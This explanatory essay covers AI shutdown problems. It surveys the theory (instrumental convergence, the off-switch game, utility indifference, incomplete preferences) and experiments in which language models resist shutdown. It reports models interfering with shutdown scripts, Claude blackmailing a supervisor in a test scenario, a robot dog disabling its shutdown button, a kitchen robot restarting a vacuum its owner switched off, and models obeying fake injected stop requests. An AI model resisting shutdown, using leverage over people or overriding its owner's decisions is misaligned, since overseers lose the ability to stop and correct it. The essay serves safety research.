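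In the 1990s, Bryson worked on a humanoid robot that did not function at all, yet many well-educated colleagues told her, unprompted, that it would be unethical to unplug it. She recommends that makers avoid giving robots a human form where they can. It also seems wise to let a robot question an order to act but never an order to stop, which it could delay only for the second or two it needs to get down safely.

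A written checklist works for hazards like table edges, but many useful refusals depend on the surroundings. GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* quotes robotics researcher George Pappas, who gives the example of pouring hot water, which is fine over a mug but terrible over a hand. Nobody can list every such case in advance, so developers increasingly depend on a trained model's judgement, which is not yet a reliable safeguard. Using only text, Barez and his colleagues got several AI-directed robots to do hazardous things, although the same robots had refused openly malicious commands.

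### Deleting a rule and limiting a network

Whether people can switch off a robot's independence depends heavily on whether the robot follows a checklist or a trained model's judgement. Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018), by the roboticist Alan Winfield, describes an experiment with a robot whose behaviour engineers had written by hand. His colleague Dieter Vanderelst programmed it to help a second robot, which stood in for a person, by calculating how good each outcome would be for that "person" and choosing the best. If a warning scored 8 and blocking the person's way scored −5, it would give the warning. The researchers made the robot aggressive by reversing the sign of this one value, so that blocking the way would score 5 and the warning −8.

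Anyone who can find the relevant line of code, including an intruder, can therefore change or completely remove the behaviour it produces. Winfield concluded that the risk of hacking was serious enough to raise doubts about putting ethical rules into driverless cars at all. Limits on autonomy carry the same risk, since a setting that lets the owner reduce a robot's freedom may also let an intruder increase it. Researchers seem to have paid less attention to hacking than to falls and collisions. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrated on physical safety and fewer on cybersecurity.

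A trained network has no such line. It consists of billions of numbers that training adjusted together, and each answer depends on a great many of them. The numbers that help a robot plan a route round a chair also help it plan other things. Researchers can sometimes locate a pattern associated with one idea and weaken it, and developers can train a model to behave differently. Such training worked well against insider trading, but in OLMo it replaced one bad behaviour with another. Developers can change how a network behaves, but they cannot remove its independent reasoning and be sure that they have left everything else intact.

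Most owners would not want a robot's independence disabled. When someone tells a modern robot to clean up a spill in a kitchen it has never seen, it looks at the room and works out a plan. Without that ability, it would need a program for every kitchen. But finding a way around a table to the spill takes much the same ability as finding a way around a rule.

Requiring approval at every step keeps a robot's ability to act independently and controls its use, but the approvals soon take a lot of time. If a robot makes 2,000 small choices in a shift and a person takes ten seconds to approve each, approvals take more than five and a half hours. If the person approves only the 20 choices that could hurt someone or cost a lot of money, they take less than four minutes. But someone has to decide which 20 those are, and if the robot's own model does it, the limit again depends on the model's judgement.

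People can switch off a robot's freedom to act, all at once or one permission at a time, as long as the switch works without the model's cooperation. They cannot switch off the model's independent reasoning and keep the rest of the model, but they can stop the model, replace it with a simpler one, or restrict what its reasoning can affect.

The father whose kitchen robot restarted the vacuum cleaner could prevent this from happening again even if the robot can still think of doing it. He could buy a vacuum cleaner that, once someone has turned it off, will not start again without a code from his phone. The kitchen robot could still work out that pressing the button would get the floor clean by seven, but pressing it would not start the vacuum cleaner.

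## Would a capable machine have reason to resist its off switch?

The kitchen robot restarted the vacuum cleaner because it needed the vacuum to get the floor clean. By the same reasoning, it should have even more reason to prevent its own shutdown, since it can't clean anything once it is switched off. Some theorists conclude that almost any capable machine would have a reason to resist shutdown, even if nobody gave it a survival instinct. Others think this conclusion rests on unjustified assumptions, and some have tried to design machines that would have no such reason.

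### The coffee robot

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gives the best-known example in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016). A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee would have a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, because it cannot fetch coffee if it is switched off. Russell thinks this incentive follows from having a goal, so people would not have to build it in.

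In 2008, the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an efficient system would try to do four things whatever its main goal: improve its own efficiency, protect its goal from change, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) explains that he started from economics, not from speculation about machine psychology. These four are instrumental goals, which a system seeks because they help with almost any other aim. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called this the instrumental convergence thesis. He paired it with the claim that intelligence and final goals are largely independent, so a very capable machine might have a mundane goal and still resist shutdown.

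Suppose the coffee robot values a delivered coffee at 1 and everything else at 0, and expects a 10% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. Leaving the switch alone is worth 0.9. If disabling the switch removes that risk but takes a little time, lowering the chance of delivery by one percentage point, disabling it is worth 0.99, so the robot disables it. But if tampering also had a 20% chance of setting off an alarm that stopped the robot for good, disabling the switch would be worth only about 0.79, and the robot would leave it alone. A machine can therefore have a reason to resist being switched off, but other reasons can outweigh it.

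A machine has reason to resist its off switch only if it has an unfinished goal, understands what the switch does and can interfere with it. A robot vacuum cleaner has only the unfinished goal. The machine must also not care about anything that counts against resisting, and philosophers have recently focused on this assumption.

### A machine with more than one goal

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that a machine may have many goals. Staying on might help it deliver coffee but conflict with respecting its owner's wishes. Without knowing all its goals and how much weight each has, nobody can conclude that it is likely to resist shutdown. The argument is even weaker if it is meant to show that machines would resist shutdown while causing a catastrophe, because a catastrophe would also ruin most goals, including delivering coffee, which requires someone to drink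 it.

Thorstad also distinguishes what a machine prefers in general from what it prefers once someone has asked it to stop. His dog would rather eat something it has found on a walk, but drops it when told to. A machine might likewise prefer to keep running but stop on request, either because it cares about the request or because it takes the request as a sign that something is wrong. His dog does not always obey him, Thorstad writes, "but he will not eat me". This is a good reply to the claim that imperfect obedience must end in disaster, but it is weaker as a prediction about AI, since people have bred dogs to live with them for thousands of years and have trained capable AI for only a few years.

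Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar have tried to make the argument mathematical. They consider a machine in a situation unlike any in its training, and assume it is equally likely to have learned any set of rewards that would have made it perform well in training. Some of these sets make shutdown the best choice in the new situation. Swapping the reward for being off with the reward for a state the machine could keep returning to turns any such set into one that leads a sufficiently patient machine to avoid shutdown. If there are nine such states, each set that favours shutdown has nine equally likely counterparts that favour staying on.

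Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these sets are equally likely. Someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will not steal an unattended albino snake just because they have never seen one, and today's models also apply what they have learned to new cases. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a similar objection to an earlier theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which Krakovna and Kramar built on. We can't infer much about what a machine will do with the goals it has from what it would do under most possible goals.

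Other critics argue that machines with different goals may well choose different intermediate steps, or that the supposed drives arise less widely and dominate less than claimed. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) concludes that the safety concern survives these criticisms but needs different evidence. That seems right. The argument for these drives cannot show that every capable machine will resist shutdown, whatever its training. It is still a serious warning about a machine trained to finish its task above all else, because such training makes it more like the coffee robot. OpenAI's "highly-persistent" research model may have been a step in that direction.

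### The off-switch game

The coffee robot is certain that fetching the coffee is worthwhile. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) instead models a robot that wants to do what is good for a person but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

For example, a tidying robot finds a pile of papers on the kitchen table. It estimates a 60% chance that they are rubbish, in which case throwing them out is worth +10 to the owner, and a 40% chance that they include her passport, in which case throwing them out is worth −10.

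| The robot's choice | Papers are rubbish (0.6) | Passport is in the pile (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw them out at once | +10 | −10 | 6 − 4 = 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask an owner who always judges correctly | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Asking is best because the owner stops the robot only when the action would have been bad. The robot therefore benefits from having a working off switch. It also has no reason to switch itself off, since it would then miss the benefit of acting when the papers are rubbish.

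Suppose the owner sometimes makes mistakes, and judges wrongly with probability *e* whether the papers are rubbish or include the passport. If they are rubbish, she lets the robot go ahead with probability 1 − *e*, which contributes 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*). If the passport is there, she wrongly lets it go ahead with probability *e*, which contributes −0.4 × 10 × *e*. Deferring to her is therefore worth 6(1 − *e*) − 4*e*, or 6 − 10*e*. Acting at once is worth 2, so the robot does better by deferring only if *e* is below 0.4. If she judged by tossing a coin, deferring would be worth only 1, and the robot would ignore her.

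The same calculation works for any level of confidence. If the robot thinks the action is good with probability *p*, acting at once is worth 20*p* − 10 and deferring is worth 10*p* − 10*e*. When *p* is above a half, deferring is better only if *e* is less than 1 − *p*. So with these payoffs, the robot defers only to someone who makes fewer mistakes than it expects to make itself.

A robot that is certain the action is worth +10 expects to get 10 by acting and 10(1 − *e*) by deferring, so it gains nothing by asking even a perfect judge and loses if she can err. Sometimes people would want a robot not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where the toddler should not have an off switch. The danger is that a wrongly confident robot would also refuse to defer to a sensible adult.

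Russell's remedy is to build machines that learn what people value by watching their choices, but never become completely certain of it. The rule above suggests that this may not be enough. A robot that has learned its owner's habits and is 95% sure about the papers is still uncertain, but it will ignore her if she is wrong more than one time in twenty. She will be better off on average if the robot's confidence is justified, but if it isn't, she can't correct the robot just when she needs to.

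Builders cannot avoid this by making the robot doubt everything. A robot that asked about every sock on the floor would be no help, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that extra doubt reduces a robot's usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from. They also note that their game is limited because the owner's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could find out another way whether the passport was in the pile, it might disable its switch, look, and decide for itself.

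*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) raises the more basic objection that the result holds only if the robot is already trying to do what is good for people, which is itself a hard problem. If its makers define "good" badly, the robot's doubt about the details does not help. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes a machine meant to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better and study the question carefully, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

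### Why rewarding shutdown can backfire

Soares and colleagues wanted machines that would accept correction even if their makers had given them the wrong goal. They called this property corrigibility, and studied it through the simple case of a button that tells a machine to shut down. They wanted a way of scoring outcomes that would lead the machine to:

1. shut down when someone presses the button;
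2. not prevent anyone from pressing it;
3. not press it itself or cause others to press it;
4. build other machines only if they obey shutdown commands too;
5. otherwise pursue its normal goal.

Rewarding a machine for shutting down when told to removes its reason to interfere only if the reward exactly equals what it expects from continuing its work. Suppose it expects 10 points from continuing. If shutdown earns only 2, it gains by keeping people away from the button. If shutdown earns 20, it gains by getting the button pressed, and if it can't reach the button, it might do something alarming so that people press it. A reward of 10 removes both incentives, but only until the machine's prospects change. If a stroke of luck makes its work worth 15, it again gains by preventing shutdown.

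An extreme version of the high reward gives the machine negative points whenever it is on. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes such a machine as fairly safe but not very useful, since it shuts itself down instead of working. In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), Goldstein and Pamela Robinson see some merit in this. If people keep the machine from its own off button while it works, a machine that learns to escape their control will then shut itself down, so its attempt would work as a tripwire. Soares and colleagues identified the plan's weakness, which is that the machine may manipulate people into switching it off, though Goldstein and Robinson think this less serious.

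Soares and colleagues argue that penalizing the machine for tampering with the button doesn't solve the problem either. The machine would still gain by avoiding shutdown, so it would look for methods the penalty didn't cover. They compare adding the penalty to putting a refrigerating element in a toaster that burns bread.

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined an AI with uncertain motives and a person holding a detonator, ready to destroy it at the first hint of defection. A clever AI would try to take control of the detonator or the person, so Armstrong proposed making it indifferent to the detonation. In the version that Soares and colleagues examined, the machine receives a reward at shutdown equal to what it would have expected to get if nobody had pressed the button. This reward rises and falls with the machine's prospects, so the machine never gains directly from a change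 in the chance of shutdown.

This compensation removes the simplest incentives but creates a stranger one. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether the machine's work is worth 10 or 0. If the machine just waits, it expects 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands on the bad side. The button would then stay unpressed only when the work was worth 10. Because the compensation for a press matches what the machine expects when the button stays unpressed, it would score 10 however the coin landed. A machine with this design might arrange its own shutdown whenever its work went badly, or interfere with a supervisor who tended to stop it when its work went well.

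Shutting down is also hard to define. If a machine is running a building site, stopping every crane at once might endanger people below, but taking down everything it has started would require it to stay on for days. Humanoids pose the same problem on a smaller scale because they need power to stop safely.

In 2015, Soares and colleagues knew of no solution that met all five requirements. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still treats designing a machine that stays indifferent to correction as an unsolved problem. But *Corrigibility Transformation* offers a way to convert any goal into a version that meets every requirement except the one about building other machines, and an extension to address that one. Developers would still have to train a model that has the converted goal, and training often produces goals they did not choose.

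The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks ordinary training might succeed where the formulas fail. *The Veto Variable* explains his view that developers who reward deference and penalise avoiding shutdown could plausibly produce a machine whose corrigibility is stable. If he is right, developers would need good evidence that the training had worked, which a formula cannot give them, rather than a perfect scoring rule.

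### Learning nothing from interruptions

A robot that learns by trial and error might learn to avoid its supervisor without reasoning about off switches. Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong tried to prevent this in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). Orseau explained in the World Economic Forum's *What if robots decide they want to take control?* that a machine that expects a reward but can predict its shutdown will resist in order to get the reward. The paper's method lets a person take control temporarily while the machine treats the interruption as its own choice.

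Whether a machine learns to avoid being stopped depends on how it learns. Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points by a short route and 8 by a long one, but on half its short trips a supervisor stops it halfway and sends it home with nothing. A common learning method called Sarsa calculates a route's value from what the robot actually went on to do, so the short route is worth (10 + 0) / 2 = 5. The robot switches to the long route and has in effect learned to avoid the supervisor. Another method, Q-learning, calculates the value from the best thing the robot could have done from the halfway point, which was to carry on and earn 10. A robot using this method keeps taking the short route, even though the supervisor keeps stopping it.

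Orseau and Armstrong found that Q-learning is already safely interruptible in this sense and that engineers can fairly easily modify Sarsa to make it so. They said it was unclear whether all learning methods could easily be made safely interruptible. The main objection is that their result concerns what a machine learns from interruptions, not what it can work out by thinking about them. A robot directed by a language model could have read thousands of descriptions of off switches before anyone interrupted it. Their method helps keep training from accidentally creating resistance, but it would not remove the coffee robot's reason to resist.

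### No preference about when to stop

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calls the task of building useful machines that neither prevent nor cause their own shutdown "the shutdown problem". He has proved that, under some ordinary-looking conditions, a machine will avoid both only if it values a longer and a shorter working life exactly equally. Any small improvement to one would make the machine prefer it. Thorstad replies that the theorem leaves out what a machine might learn or care about once someone asks it to stop. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley proposes dropping one of the theorem's conditions, that the machine must be able to rank every pair of outcomes.

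In Thornley's ice cream example, someone has no preference between pistachio and mint, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but prefers mint with chips to plain mint. No set of scores can represent these preferences, because pistachio would need the same score as both kinds of mint, which have different scores. People often have such incomplete preferences. Thornley wants machines to have preferences between working lives of the same length but none between lives of different lengths.

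His example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and whose owner wants to switch it off after the first period of work. To resist, the machine must give up one paperclip.

| When the machine stops | Paperclips if it allows shutdown | Paperclips if it resists |
|---|---|---|
| After the first period | 1 (90% likely) | 0 (10% likely) |
| After the second period | 3 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) |
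| Average | 1.2 | 1.8 |

A machine that maximised the average would resist, because 1.8 is more than 1.2. Thornley's machine ignores how likely each row is and compares the options one row at a time. Allowing shutdown is better in both rows, so the machine allows it. Thornley argues that in almost every real case, resisting uses up some time or energy that the machine could have spent on its goal, and that this small loss is enough to make it allow shutdown. His machine behaves roughly like a person who is certain that nothing they do can change their chance of dying at any moment.

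A robot like this would still have the usual reasons to avoid being hit by a car, because Thornley defines shutdown as receiving a particular signal, and a collision does not count. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024), Thornley, Roman and colleagues train such machines with a reward that shrinks when a machine keeps choosing to run for the same length of time. This method has worked well in simple simulated agents. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines the idea with uncertainty about what people want, and requires that the machine's preferences about its work and about shutdown do not affect each other.

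The main objection is that a machine with no interest in how long it lasts may behave badly or uselessly. Thornley himself gives the example of a machine that can earn its owner $1 honestly or steal $2. Either way, it will earn another $100 if it is still running afterwards. Theft makes shutdown 99% likely, so stealing earns about $3 on average, while honesty earns $100. The machine still steals, because theft brings in more if it is shut down ($2 rather than $1) and more if it keeps running ($102 rather than $101). Thornley replies that the owner can at least switch it off and retrain it to avoid theft, and repeat this as often as necessary.

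Thorstad calls the loss of performance a "safety tax". He compares the machine to someone who argues that he will be richer if he doesn't pay his taxes, whether or not he goes to jail, and ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley answers this kind of criticism by saying that his machine is not making a mistake, because it has no preference between a short life and a long one. But its owner may have a preference. If she reached for the wrong robot's switch by accident, the robot would not spend even a second telling her. Many owners might accept that in a machine that could do serious harm, but it seems harder to justify in one that folds laundry.

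### Someone else's switch

Most of this theory concerns one machine and its own switch. The fourth requirement of Soares and colleagues is an exception, and the version of indifference that they examined fails it completely. If a machine with that design writes the software for a fleet of diggers, it will not sacrifice even a little of its normal work to make the diggers obey a shutdown command. Armstrong's own version avoids this failure, but according to Soares and colleagues it still leads a machine to act as if it had false beliefs, and so to take bad gambles. Thornley thinks new machines would be less of a problem with his design, because the easiest way for his machines to get help is to copy themselves, and the copies would not resist shutdown either. He concedes that in some cases such a machine would prefer to build a robot that resists shutdown on its behalf, but he expects the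 cost of building one to rule this out in practice.

A machine may also have a reason to protect another machine that it did not build. Suppose the father has switched off the vacuum cleaner, and the kitchen robot has the preferences Thornley recommends and may have to stop after one hour or two. If it leaves the vacuum cleaner off, it finishes 4 jobs in one hour or 8 in two. If it restarts the vacuum cleaner, the two machines finish 6 jobs an hour, minus one job lost to the restart, for a total of 5 or 11. Restarting is better for both lengths, so the robot does it. It would not resist if the father switched it off, but it would reverse his decision to switch off the vacuum cleaner.

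This reasoning requires no loyalty between machines, and the kitchen robot would treat a dishwasher the same way. It differs from a reluctance to harm a peer, which might explain the results of the peer-preservation experiments, because a robot that reasoned this way would abandon a peer as soon as the peer stopped being useful.

Thornley mentions that his method could apply to other situations where people want a machine to have no preference. An engineer might train the kitchen robot to compare two outcomes only if the robot stops at the same time in both and so does the vacuum cleaner. This would make the robot neutral about the vacuum cleaner's switch too, but the number of combinations of stopping times grows quickly as machines are added. If each machine has two possible stopping times, there are 2 combinations for one machine and 1,024 for ten. The engineer would also need to know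 in advance which machines the robot would meet.

The off-switch game fits the father's decision more naturally. He switched off the vacuum cleaner because of the noise. A robot unsure what he wanted would take this as evidence that he preferred quiet to a clean floor by seven, whether he had switched off that robot or another machine.

But other machines can also weaken a robot's reason to defer, because they are another source of information. Suppose a robot starts from even odds and, after looking at the pile of papers, is 60% sure they are rubbish. It asks four other robots, and they all agree. If it treats the five opinions as independent and equally reliable, it becomes about 88% sure, and it will now ignore an owner who is wrong more than 12% of the time, instead of 40%. But if all five run the same model and saw the same photograph, the other four opinions add no information, and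 the robot should still be only 60% sure. An owner who is wrong one time in five could have stopped the robot when it was alone, but the five together would throw out the papers, including her passport, without asking her.

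## What do AI systems do when they are about to be shut down?

Theory doesn't settle whether a real machine would resist its off switch, so researchers have run experiments. They give a language model a job, tell it partway through that it will be shut down, and record what it does. Many of the best-known results come from 2025 models. Companies have since released newer ones, so the rates of resistance measured in the older models can't be assumed to hold for the systems people use now.

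### Maths problems and a warning

The most widely reported test is *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents. They gave 13 models simple maths problems, which each model had to request one at a time. Partway through, a message warned the model that its next request would shut down the computer it was working on, leaving its job unfinished. The researchers counted a model as resisting only if it avoided the shutdown and answered more problems.

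*Existential Indifference* (2026) puts the total number of shutdown trials at more than 100,000. When the instructions didn't mention shutdown, 8 of the 13 models interfered with it at least once in 1,000 trials, ScienceAlert reports. Thorstad says that what he calls the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, interfered at rates between 88% and 95%. Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 3 always allowed the shutdown. Grok 3 and Grok 4 are both made by xAI, so successive models from one company can behave very differently.

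The researchers then told the models to allow the shutdown. This reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but it had much less effect on Grok 4.

| Instruction to Grok 4 | Trials in which it resisted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown | 93% |
| Allow the shutdown | 72% |
| Allow it even if the task is unfinished | 67% |
| Give it priority over "literally any other instruction" | 2% |
| Allow the shutdown (placed in the system prompt) | 97% |

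The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that should carry more authority than a user's message. Moving the shutdown instruction there made most of the tested models more likely to resist shutdown. A company that put its shutdown rule in the system prompt could therefore have increased the risk of resistance.

### Survival, persistence or confusion?

A model might interfere with a shutdown to preserve itself, to finish its task, or because it has misunderstood what people want. Headlines tended to give the first explanation, but Palisade Research favoured the second. Its *Help keep AI under human control* concludes that current training seems to produce models that "go hard" at tasks. Palisade spokesman Petr Lebedev told ScienceAlert that training rewards a model for getting past obstacles, and that a person who wants to switch it off looks like another obstacle.

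The three explanations predict different results when researchers change the test:

| Change to the test | Wish to survive | Persistence in the task | Misunderstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown comes after the task is finished | Resistance continues | Resistance stops | Resistance stops |
| Instructions clearly put shutdown first | Resistance continues | Resistance falls, perhaps not to zero | Resistance stops |
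| Shutdown will be permanent | Resistance rises | No change | No change |
| Someone cancels the task | Resistance continues | Resistance falls | Depends on how clear the message is |

These predictions assume a fairly strong wish to survive. A weak one might give way to a clear order and never show up.

### Clearer instructions

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind examined whether the model had misunderstood its instructions. They rebuilt the maths test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro through each version 1,000 times. Their measure was stricter than Palisade's because the model had to make the request that triggered the shutdown as its next action. They counted it as a failure if the model first looked around or tried to save its work.

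Gemini complied with shutdown in 7% of runs when it had no instruction about it, and in 84% when the researchers told it in advance that it must comply. In the other 16%, Gemini wrote that it needed to finish its task or at least avoid losing its answers. It had two conflicting instructions, and nobody had told it which mattered more.

The researchers then told Gemini that shutdown came before everything else. They also told it to keep requesting problems, because it had sometimes tried to comply by doing nothing. Compliance rose to 100%, and stayed there when they added that they would wipe the model and replace it with a newer one. With this wording, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run.

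In another version, the researchers used the less clear instructions again but asked for the shutdown only after the model had handed in its answers. All three models complied every time. This is hard to reconcile with a strong wish to survive, since a shutdown after the task is as final as one during it.

A reader objected that the advance warning was clear, since a person told to take a maths quiz and to let go of their pen if anybody tries to take it wouldn't hide the pen. The reply was that Gemini seemed to treat the task as something more like an escape room. In 89% of the runs in which it failed to comply despite the warning, its reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge.

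Palisade had meanwhile tested its own clearer instructions. Futurism's *Go Out Swinging* quotes Palisade's finding that clarity reduces resistance but "often does not eliminate it". Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's wording in their version of the test and agreed that it worked less well than theirs. They did not test Grok 4, the model that had resisted most persistently.

A small replication published by BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, tested o4-mini using Palisade's code. The model resisted shutdown in about 15 of 100 runs, and in none of another 100 with wording based on DeepMind's. The second result doesn't rule out occasional resistance, because a model that resists 3% of the time would still go 100 runs without resisting about one time in twenty. Even 1,000 runs without resistance cannot rule out a rate of 0.3%.

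The two groups disagree less than the headlines suggest, because neither thinks the maths test shows a wish to survive. They disagree more about how reassuring it is that the right wording works. The DeepMind researchers say that resistance could return in a modified test. An operator who writes a reasonable instruction can't know, before trying it, whether it will work every time or 84% of the time.

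### Threats of permanent shutdown

Some other results do fit a wish to survive. Palisade found that models resisted more when told that after a shutdown "you will never run again", according to TRT World's *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn*. Neither persistence nor confusion predicts this, because the maths stays unfinished whether or not the model ever runs again. But this warning also makes the test more like the stories of rebellious machines that models may imitate. In DeepMind's test, the threat of deletion made no difference once the instructions were clear.

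In a more elaborate test, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) gave Claude access to a fictional company's emails, from which it could infer that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Anthropic tried similar scenarios on 16 models and found blackmail rates as high as 96%. Models resorted to blackmail more often when their written reasoning treated the scenario as real, so suspicion of a test does not explain the blackmail, though it might explain Gemini's behaviour.

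A reader of the DeepMind post pointed out that models in Anthropic's study seemed to resist even when nobody had given them a specific goal, which counts against persistence as the whole explanation. However, Anthropic had deliberately left the models few milder ways to respond. When Gomez later gave ten models an outside channel for raising concerns, the blackmail rate fell from 38.7% to 1.2%. Two models in that experiment used sensitive information as leverage even when nothing threatened them or their goals, and none of the three explanations covers this.

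*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested for self-interest without using blackmail. The researchers asked each model whether to replace a piece of software with an upgrade, casting it once as the software in use and once as the upgrade. The figures were the same both times, so an impartial model would give the same answer, but most of the models did not. They emphasized the costs of switching when they were the software in use and dismissed the same costs when they were the upgrade. The bias was worst when the upgrade was only slightly better. A Claude Sonnet model had the lowest rate of bias, at 3.5%.

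This looks like self-interest, but the model may just be playing its assigned role, as a lawyer argues for whichever client she has. The researchers could test this by casting the model as an outside consultant to one side. If it were just as biased on a client's behalf, that would be evidence of role-playing.

Self-preservation was also rare in some tests. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* found it in 1% of cases for GPT-4o and 2% for Gemini 3 Flash, but both rates rose steeply when the scenario included another AI.

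### A robot dog

Palisade Research also ran a version of its test on a robot. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, released in February 2026, a language model controlled a robot dog and had to patrol a room. The model received images from the dog's camera and sent it movement commands. The room contained a big red button labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN", and pressing it would shut the robot down at its next action.

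When the model saw a person press the button, it sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown, in 3 of 10 trials with the physical robot dog and 52 of 100 simulated trials. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown reduced this behaviour but did not eliminate it in the simulation. Ten trials are too few to show that the model resisted less often on the physical robot. If the true rate were 52%, about one in seven sets of ten trials would contain three or fewer cases of resistance.

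The model could prevent the shutdown because it could change the software that carried it out. If Palisade's button had worked like the emergency stop on a factory arm, the model might have tried to interfere but could not have kept the dog running. The experiment is good evidence that builders should put a robot's stop mechanism where its model cannot alter it, but weaker evidence about how often robots in ordinary use would resist shutdown.

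The dog's job also differs from a maths quiz because a patrol has no natural end. DeepMind got full compliance by asking for the shutdown once the work was done, but that point never comes for a security robot, or for many robots that clean or care for people. If persistence in finishing a task causes the resistance, these robots will have unfinished work whenever someone tries to switch them off.

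### How newer models respond

The broadest evidence on 2026 models comes from *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), which tests them without a specially constructed scenario. It takes recordings of AI agents working on software, cuts each one off partway, inserts a request to stop, and notes how a model responds. One of the researchers is Elliott Thornley, who proposed machines with no preference about how long they run.

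The researchers used 50 tasks from each of two standard benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and 50 recorded sessions with real software developers. They tested seven models with six versions of the request at ten points in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests. The model could check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its authorised operator. The researchers also ran a smaller set of tests without signatures, and another in which they hid a fake stop request in a file or query result that the model read during its task.

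| Model | Ignored or put off a request, Terminal-Bench | Same, developers' sessions | Same, Terminal-Bench without signatures | Fake requests obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 6.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 1.8% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 0% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 0% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
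| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 0% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0% | 0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 93% of Palisade's trials, while Grok 4.6 ignored 0.4% of the requests to stop in Biyani and colleagues' tests. This does not show that xAI fixed the problem, because the two groups measured different behavior. Palisade counted interference with a shutdown mechanism. Biyani and colleagues counted failures to stop when asked, and their models had no shutdown mechanism to interfere with. Under their scoring, a model that persuaded its operator never to send a request would also get a perfect score.

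A model that rarely resists shutdown can still be unsafe in other ways. GPT-5.6 Sol stopped almost every time in these tests, but with its cyber filters switched off, it directed about 5% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, and nobody had asked those agents to stop.

Several results point to persistence. In about 61% of the failures to stop in the developers' sessions, the model had already checked the signature and found it genuine. In one case, Kimi verified a request and then put off stopping because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". DeepSeek's failures on SWE-bench rose from 1.6% near the start of a recording to 6.1% near the end. In all three sets of tests, models complied most readily when they were told that the task had been cancelled, as one would expect if they were trying to finish it.

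Some failures to stop were also due to misunderstanding. Kimi received a message that it had nearly used up its budget and must stop, but treated this as a reason to hurry. In the developers' sessions, almost a fifth of the failures came from models that agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone. On Terminal-Bench, the most common stated reason for not stopping was that the request looked suspicious. Most of those cases came from Qwen, which seldom used the signature check.

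A wish to keep existing was not among the main reasons the models gave. Their stated reasons may not be the real ones, though, and they gave no reason in about half of the failures on SWE-bench.

Models may have complied partly because they recognised a test. Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. The average was about 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench, but 0.79 for the developers' sessions, close to the 0.81 that the same judges gave to transcripts of real use. Recognising a test therefore probably does not fully explain the low rates in the developers' sessions.

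### Stopping for the right person

The results without signatures show why complete obedience would not be ideal either. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rarely ignored a genuine request, also obeyed most of the fake ones, while Qwen ignored every fake and nearly half of the genuine requests. A security robot that behaved like Gemini might stop for a burglar holding a sign that said "emergency halt", while one that behaved like Qwen might keep going when its owner shouted at it to stop.

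A signature reduces the conflict, and so does a button on the robot's body, because a burglar would have to get close enough to press it. A robot that refuses a spoken or written order may not announce its refusal. In 77% of the failures in the tests without signatures, the model said nothing about the request and kept working.

### Why the reason matters for later systems

If the robot dog keeps walking after someone presses the button, that person needs a way to stop it that does not depend on the model. This is true whether the dog is trying to preserve itself, is trying to finish its patrol or has treated the button as part of a game.

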